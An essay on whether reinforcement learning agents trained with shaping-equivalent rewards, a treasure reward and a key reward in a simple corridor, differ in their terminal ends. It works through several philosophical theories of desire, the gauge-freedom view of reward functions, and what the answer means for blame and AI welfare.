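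In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata is more hopeful about understanding whole networks. The paper's working hypothesis is that individual neurons are much easier to interpret than researchers had thought, even in models with trillions of parameters. In an early image-recognition network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense, but after ordinary improvements to the design, at least 99% did. If this also holds for agents, we may be able to find the neurons that respond to keys and those that respond to treasure. We would expect to find both kinds in an agent that wants the treasure and in one that wants the key, since either agent has to recognize the key to pick it up and the door to open it.

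## Is there a fact about which end is terminal?

Two neighbors walk their dogs every morning, one for the exercise and the other for the dog's sake. We assume this difference is real before we know how to detect it, and we expect it to show in their behavior eventually, such as in what each does after the dog dies. The agents trained on the treasure reward and the key reward challenge that assumption, because no environment makes them act differently. They can still differ in what they store and how they learned. Whether those differences mean they have different ends depends on what a desire is.

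If desires are dispositions to act, the two agents have the same ends. If a desire is whatever drives reward learning, their ends differ. If a means is something an agent wants because of another desire and a belief, the answer depends on how the agent is built, and for some agents there is no answer. None of the philosophers below wrote about potential-based shaping, so these verdicts are inferences from their theories.

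### Desires as dispositions to act

The most widely held theory defines desire in terms of action. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Robert Stalnaker's version in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. They point out that such theories require no particular internal structure, so even a simple reinforcement learning agent might qualify.

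The theory implies that our two agents have the same desires, because they have the same dispositions. It also suggests that the key is a means for both of them. Neither agent has any interest in a key that leads to a dead end. Suppose a new door leads from S straight to the treasure. The full key reward gives 10 for going through it, since shaping adds 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 to the original 10. (The key reward gives nothing for the treasure only if the agent already holds the key.) Both agents value the new door at 10 and fetching the key at 9, so both leave the key where it is.

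Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett reach a similar conclusion through their theories of interpretation. In their view, an agent has certain beliefs and desires if its behavior makes sense as that of a rational agent who has them. Davidson held that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything about what a speaker believes. Dennett compared beliefs and desires to centers of gravity, which are useful for describing real patterns but aren't extra objects inside things. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett challenges the assumption that beliefs must either exist outright or not exist at all.

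Dennett also held that if two rival interpretations made equally good sense of everything an agent did, no deeper fact would make one of them correct. This view applies to the case of the treasure and the key. He thought such ties were very improbable, but shaping produces them for every agent.

Davidson compared this kind of indeterminacy to measuring temperature on different scales. Davies (1999), in *Davidson, indeterminacy, and measurement*, describes the underlying idea that we identify a person's state of mind by its place on a scale, as we do with an object's temperature. According to *Measuring the Mental*, Davidson applied the comparison to all mental states, not only to the meanings of words. A room at 20 °C is also at 68 °F, and both numbers are correct. Perhaps the treasure reward and the key reward are likewise two ways of recording the same preferences.

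David Lewis's theory fits this group less neatly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis took a desire to be an internal state that plays enough of the commonsense roles of desire. If the only role that matters is producing action, the two agents have the same desires, because the numbers that differ between them don't affect what they choose. But another commonsense role of desire is to make us pleased when we get what we want and displeased when we don't. When all rewards stop, the key agent's prediction fails at the key and the treasure agent's fails at the treasure. Someone who counted those errors as a kind of disappointment could use Lewis's theory to argue that the agents want different things.

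### Reward functions and gauge freedom

Jenner and colleagues compare shaping to a gauge transformation, a change in how physicists describe a system that leaves its behavior the same. This is a closer parallel than converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which takes one formula for all temperatures, because shaping can adjust every state by a different amount.

In classical mechanics, a function called the Lagrangian assigns a number to each moment of a motion, based on position, speed and time. Physicists call the sum of these numbers over the whole motion the action. A system follows a path for which tiny changes leave the action unchanged. A gauge transformation adds to the Lagrangian the rate of change of some function Φ of position and time, which changes the action by Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. For example, adding three times a ball's velocity raises the action by three times the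 distance between its starting point and its end point. Every path between those points gains the same amount, so the ball follows the same path as before.

In the comparison, the reward function corresponds to the Lagrangian, the return to the total, and the best history to the path the system follows. Jenner and colleagues warn that the match is imperfect because classical mechanics is deterministic and treats time as continuous, while reinforcement learning usually has discrete steps and random outcomes.

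They say that for purposes such as finding the best policy, all that matters is which family of shaping-equivalent rewards a reward function belongs to. They draw no conclusions about desire, but a philosopher could say the same about ends. On this view, the family would be real, and its members would be different ways of writing it down. There would still be plenty of facts about what an agent wants. For example, the treasure reward with a bonus of 1 for the key belongs to a different family, and an agent with that reward takes a dead-end key. All members of one family rank the histories from a given state in the same order and with the same differences in value. But there would be no answer to whether the agent "really" gets its reward at the key or at the treasure.

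Choosing one member to stand for the whole family is often convenient, for instance when measuring how far apart two reward functions are. Physicists call a similar choice fixing a gauge. Jenner and colleagues prove that each family has exactly one member in which the reward on the steps out of each state equals γ times the reward on the steps into it. This member also has the smallest sum of squared rewards. The sum can weight some steps more than others, and Jenner and colleagues stress that someone has to choose the weights.

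The result can depend entirely on that choice. The table applies the rule to the corridor. The first row repeats our earlier calculation, which gave all four actions equal weight. Each later row shows the values the rewards approach as the weight on the listed actions grows.

| Actions with the most weight | go | wait | open | return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | −0.86 | −0.96 | 0.29 | −1.07 | None of the three named rewards |
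| go, wait, return | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | Treasure reward |
| wait, open | 9 | 0 | 0 | −10 | Key reward |
| go, open | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | −1.9 | Deviation reward |

The same rule, applied to the same family of reward functions, can identify the treasure, the key or the avoidance of mistakes as the agent's terminal end, depending on the weights used, and nothing about the agent determines which weights to use.

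A more natural choice might be the sparsest reward function, the one that is nonzero for the fewest steps. In the corridor, this is the treasure reward, the only member of its family with just one nonzero reward among the four actions. That probably explains why "it wants the treasure" sounds plainly true of both agents, while "it wants the key and hates giving it up" sounds contrived. But other descriptions may also be true, even if they are less convenient. Astronomers, for example, use sun-centered coordinates to study planets but earth-centered ones to point a telescope.

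### The realist's reply

A realist about ends thinks that only one reward in a shaping-equivalent family correctly describes the agent's ends. Consider an agent that loses 1.11 on every step until it leaves the corridor. As we saw earlier, this reward is shaping-equivalent to the treasure reward, so the sparsest description of the agent is that it wants the treasure. Suppose that the −1.11 stands for pain. Someone hurrying across hot sand to escape it and someone hurrying toward a friend could take the same steps at the same speed. It seems absurd for convention to settle whether the first person is in pain.

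The realist can also dispute what the comparison with physics shows. In ordinary mechanics, only differences in energy matter, so physicists can put zero wherever they like. In general relativity, energy curves spacetime, so the choice of zero makes a physical difference. A quantity that looks like a convention in one theory can turn out to be real in a broader one. The theory of optimal choice covers only choice, but creatures with desires also feel, learn and remember, so a theory that included these might determine which of their ends are terminal.

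Two cases give independent reasons to think that behavior isn't enough to settle what an agent wants. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) recounts Warren Quinn's case of a man who turns on every radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from it and can't say why he does it. He is disposed to turn on radios, but it seems wrong to say that he wants them on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reverse case from Galen Strawson, in which creatures can feel pleasure and displeasure but have no disposition to act. They still seem to desire the things that would please them.

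These cases support the realist about people, because we have evidence of people's feelings besides the routes they choose. They don't yet support the realist about the agents in the corridor, because nothing shows that a reward of −1.11 in a training program hurts or that a reward of 9 for a key pleases. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that if desires are dispositions to feel pleasure and artificial systems can't be conscious, then such systems have no desires. A realist who thinks the two agents have different ends needs a theory on which the reward itself makes their ends different.

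### Desire as what drives learning

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder have such a theory. As Pober explains, they hold that to desire something intrinsically is "to constitute P as a reward", where P is the thing desired and a reward is whatever triggers a particular kind of learning. The brain's reward system tracks the reward it is receiving and the reward it predicts next. When it receives more than it predicted, it sends a positive signal that makes the same behavior more likely in future, much like the error δ in Q-learning.

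In their example, an inexperienced dancer named Juan matches his partner's step, and his partner smiles. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, he wanted the smile, probably as an instance of the approval he wants for its own sake. The desire is the lasting arrangement of his reward system that makes signs of approval produce such signals. It isn't the momentary signal, since Juan still wants approval when he is asleep.

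On this theory, the key seems to be a terminal end for the key agent, and the penalty for walking back makes that agent averse to losing the key. (Arpaly and Schroeder trace aversions to a separate punishment system.) The treasure agent's only end is the treasure.

But the two Q-learners described earlier make identical updates, though one has the key reward and the other has the treasure reward and higher starting estimates at K. On its first trip, each has an error of 9 when it takes the key. If whatever triggers the learning signal is a reward, then the key is a reward for both learners, even though one receives nothing for it.

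The best reply uses Arpaly and Schroeder's distinction between received and expected reward. They identify desires with received reward and reject identifying them with expected reward, because a prediction can be true or false and a desire can't. The learner with the key reward gets its 9 from the reward term r, so it desires the key. The learner with the treasure reward gets its 9 from the term for what comes next, γ max Q(s', a'), so it expects high reward from getting the key but doesn't desire the key.

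The reply is consistent, and it relies on a real difference, since the two learners react differently if we stop all rewards. However, it changes how the theory identifies an end. The same events drive the same learning in both learners, so "what drives learning" no longer identifies an end. What counts as an end now depends on which part of the mechanism supplies the number, and an engineer can move the number from one part to the other without changing anything the learner goes on to do in its task.

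In animals, reward and starting expectation may be hard to tell apart. Evolution could have made sweetness rewarding in itself, or it could have given us a high starting expectation of what follows a sweet taste. If a liking for sweetness survived years of artificial sweetener, that would be evidence against a mere expectation, which experience should correct. It would also be evidence against a shaped reward, because full shaping would include a penalty after each disappointing drink. The evidence would favor a plain bonus for sweetness, which belongs to a different family of reward functions, but it wouldn't help us choose between a shaped reward and an expectation.

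Arpaly and Schroeder's definition also implies, oddly, that an agent has no intrinsic desires once we end training and delete the code that supplied the rewards. The agent still walks to the key and opens the door, but it no longer has the reward system that the definition requires.

### Desire as expected reward

Pober keeps the link with the reward system but identifies desire with expected reward. In one of Pober's examples, Marge is disgusted by the idea of frog legs but tries them to be polite and loves them. In another, Homer's mouth waters as he unwraps a candy bar he loved as a child, but he finds it far too sweet. Arpaly and Schroeder have to say that Marge already wanted something that frog legs provide, and that Homer wanted a taste he wrongly thought the candy bar would have, not the candy bar itself. Pober finds it more natural to say that Homer wanted the candy bar and that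 Marge came to want frog legs only after she tried them.

Pober also argues that a desire has to move us before we get what we want, whereas the system registers received reward only once we have it. Pober answers the objection that predictions can be true or false by arguing that a belief and a desire can have exactly the same content, such as that tomorrow will be sunny. They differ in what we should do about a mismatch. We should revise the belief to fit the weather, but we would change the weather to fit the desire if we could.

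Identifying desire with expected reward could make it impossible to distinguish ends from means. The treasure agent expects a return of 10 once it holds the key, the same return it expects from opening the door. Pober avoids this problem by distinguishing things that are directly rewarding from the cues that predict them. In a 1992 experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, monkeys got apple juice if they pressed the left of two levers when a light blinked. At first, their reward systems responded when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned the task, their reward systems responded when the light blinked. Pober concludes that the monkeys want the juice, and that wanting it consists in having a reward system that responds to cues for juice.

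On Pober's theory, the key in the corridor is a cue for the treasure in the treasure agent. In the key agent, the key is directly rewarding, and the cue is whatever the agent perceives at the start. So Pober's theory and the original have the same implications for the two agents once they are trained. They differ about the untrained treasure agent, which on Pober's theory doesn't want the treasure until it has learned to expect it.

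This distinguishes ends from means only by relying on received reward, which makes juice directly rewarding and the light a mere cue. That reliance matters for the Q-learner that starts with an estimate of 10 at K, because it responds to the key on its first trip, before anything has followed the key. Pober requires a real association in the brain between the cue and the thing desired, and at that point the learner has none. It expects reward, but not from anything in particular. Training doesn't fully solve the problem, because although the estimate at K becomes a correct prediction of the treasure, the table records only an amount, not what the amount is for.

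Pober adds that a cue can become something we want for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar example from Schroeder, in which a mother's presence regularly comes before food and a dry bottom until the child wants her presence for itself. In ordinary Q-learning, repeated pairing raises the estimated value of the key but doesn't change the reward function. An agent whose reward function also changed with experience could start out wanting the treasure and end up wanting keys for their own sake.

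### When one desire rests on another

On the traditional view, someone wants a train ticket because they want to be in Paris and believe the ticket will get them there. If they lose either that desire or that belief, they should stop wanting the ticket. To apply this view to a trained agent, we have to find something in the agent that could be this kind of dependence.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes two ways an agent can come to act for the sake of what follows. One is to plan ahead using a stored model of what each action leads to and how much reward to expect. If the treasure agent works like this, it takes the key because its model has an entry for the treasure's reward and others recording that the key and the door lead there. Changing either kind of entry immediately stops it from seeking the key, without retraining. A key agent of the same design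 has an entry for the key's reward and opens the door because every alternative brings a penalty.

For planners of this kind, there is a good case that one end really is terminal. When we say that someone wants a ticket only as a means, we are claiming something about what would happen if one belief or desire changed and the others stayed the same. The two planners would respond differently to such a change, even though swapping one whole list of rewards for the other wouldn't change any plan.

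In Q-learning, by contrast, the estimate for taking the key depends on the estimate for opening the door only during training. The first rises because the second has already risen, but after training the two are separate entries in a table. If we set the estimate for opening the door to 0, the treasure agent still sets off for the key, because its estimate for doing so is still 9. Only further learning would lower that estimate. Similarly, someone who once took an umbrella to stay dry may now pick it up on the way out without thinking about rain.

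Butlin argues that a system has goals because of this kind of history. We could train a system to copy the treasure agent by showing it the correct action for each state. It might act the same way in every state, but Butlin denies that it would be an agent, because its training never depended on the results of its own actions. By contrast, a reinforcement learner remains an agent after its training ends.

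If history can determine whether something has goals, it could also determine which goals are terminal, though Butlin doesn't make this further claim. The key would then be a means for the Q-learner trained with the treasure reward and an end for the one trained with the key reward. The drawback is that two systems could be exact duplicates and still have different ends. Butlin accepts a similar consequence, that a perfect replica of a person that formed by chance in a swamp wouldn't be an agent at first.

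Some agents lack even the history. When a method trains a policy network on full returns, the treasure reward and the key reward produce the same average update, and the finished network may contain nothing that links the key to the treasure. This network seems to have a routine, no part of which is an end or a means, since "terminal" and "instrumental" describe how desires are related and the network may have no desires to relate. If the key counted as a terminal end just because the network's pursuit of it rests on no other desire, every habit would be an end, including the radio man's.

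In other AI systems, the relation is easy to see. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss agents built by Park and colleagues (2023), which store their goals and observations as sentences that a language model reads to write a plan for the day. One agent, whose description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident of its simulated town and asked what activities they would like. If we deleted the sentence about the party, there would be no reason for the plan to include the invitations. We could also check whether another sentence gave a reason for the party itself.

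### Values in how an agent divides up possibilities

All these theories look for ends in behavior, rewards, expectations or plans. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that people also carry some of their values in how they divide the world into situations and options. The example is Masha, an atheist who grew up in a religious Jewish household. She no longer thinks mixing meat and dairy matters, but when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" rather than "spicy or mild?", and she still counts days from sunset. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent and partly retains her old values.

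The opposing view is that such divisions only reflect values located elsewhere. Aronowitz grants that this is right for some simple machines. Suppose that we design three robots for a set of hedge mazes, one to find its way out, one to trim the hedges and one to clear obstacles. We could give each of them the most useful way of dividing up the maze, where the usefulness of a division c is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

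Here U(π_c) is the expected return of the best plan the robot can make using that division, and C(c) is the cost of using the division. The robot trimming the hedges has to represent their height, while the robot looking for the exit may need only a floor plan. We could guess each robot's job from its division alone, but only because the designers chose the division to suit the reward.

Factors other than current rewards shape how people divide experience into events. In one experiment that Aronowitz cites, French speakers were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when a moving object changed direction, in line with how the two languages describe motion. Old divisions can also outlast the values that produced them, because reorganizing memory takes time and effort. Aronowitz argues that since a person's current rewards neither produce nor predict these divisions, the divisions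 are part of what the person values and not just a sign of it.

One could reply that Masha merely has an old habit of thought. Aronowitz answers that treating divisions as values better explains how values can improve. Hamza always picks the option he thinks is best for birds, but he sorts windows by the number of panes when the coating matters more. On the usual view, he only has to fix his categories. Aronowitz thinks he could resolve the conflict by changing either his categories or his concern for birds. This view seems more persuasive for Masha, whose categories come from something she once cared about, than for Hamza, who may just not have thought about coatings.

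Even if Aronowitz is right about people, the argument doesn't settle which end is terminal in the corridor. A potential assigns a number to each state, and the states are the agent's divisions of the corridor. The treasure agent and the key agent both divide it into S, K and T, so they have the same values in this respect. Shaping also doesn't affect which division is most useful, because it changes the return of every plan from the start by the same amount, provided that the potential never varies within one of the agent's categories. Aronowitz acknowledges in a note that one division can be the best for many different rewards.

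The proviso can help us rule out some terminal ends. Suppose that "go" and "open" are the same action, "move forward". An agent could then reach the treasure while distinguishing only two situations, "no treasure yet" and "treasure". The key reward makes no sense for this agent, because the agent doesn't register whether it holds the key, so we would have good reason to deny that it wants the key for its own sake. But we still can't say whether it wants the treasure or wants the waiting to end, because a potential of 11.1 for "no treasure yet" turns the reward of 10 for the treasure into a reward of −1.11 for every step.

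### What depends on the answer

For people, the choice of theory can affect whom we blame. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that we deserve blame only for what our intrinsic desires lead us to do. Addictive drugs make the reward system expect more reward than they deliver. Arpaly and Schroeder therefore argue that part of an addict's motivation doesn't come from desire, so the addict deserves less blame. The addict resembles the Q-learner with a high starting estimate, except that the drug keeps experience from correcting the estimate. Pober replies that if desire is expected reward, the extra motivation is also desire and this argument fails, though there may be other reasons to blame addicts less.

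The answer could also matter to an agent's welfare, if it has any. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss the popular theory that a life goes well to the extent that one gets what one wants. Suppose the power fails just after each agent has picked up the key. If Arpaly and Schroeder are right about desire, the key agent has already got what it wanted and the treasure agent has not. If desires are dispositions to act, the power cut is equally bad for both. So on the theories that most readily grant desires to simple agents, the timing of reward makes no difference to how well those desires are satisfied. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider Chris Heathwood's view that things contribute to our welfare only if they genuinely attract us, not if we are merely disposed to pursue them. They suggest that rote habits might not count as genuine attraction, which would exclude a network that only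 follows a routine.

If rewards felt good or bad, designers could change how an agent's life felt without changing its behavior. For instance, a potential of −100 at S adds 100 to every return from the start. In the talk discussed in the last section, Butlin gives a reason to doubt this in the simplest case. A simple network acts before its reward arrives, so the reward can't be part of an experience the network has while processing its input. Shifting a reward from the treasure to the key would therefore not change the timing of any pleasure in such a network.

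Butlin regards value estimates like AlphaGo's, which affect its choice of moves, as better candidates. He proposes that a state of this kind must evaluate something present or imagined, motivate a response to it, perhaps feed into further thinking, and be conscious. If the treasure agent and the key agent met these conditions, they could feel different at K, where the treasure agent's estimate is 10 and the key agent's is 0, but both would open the door either way.
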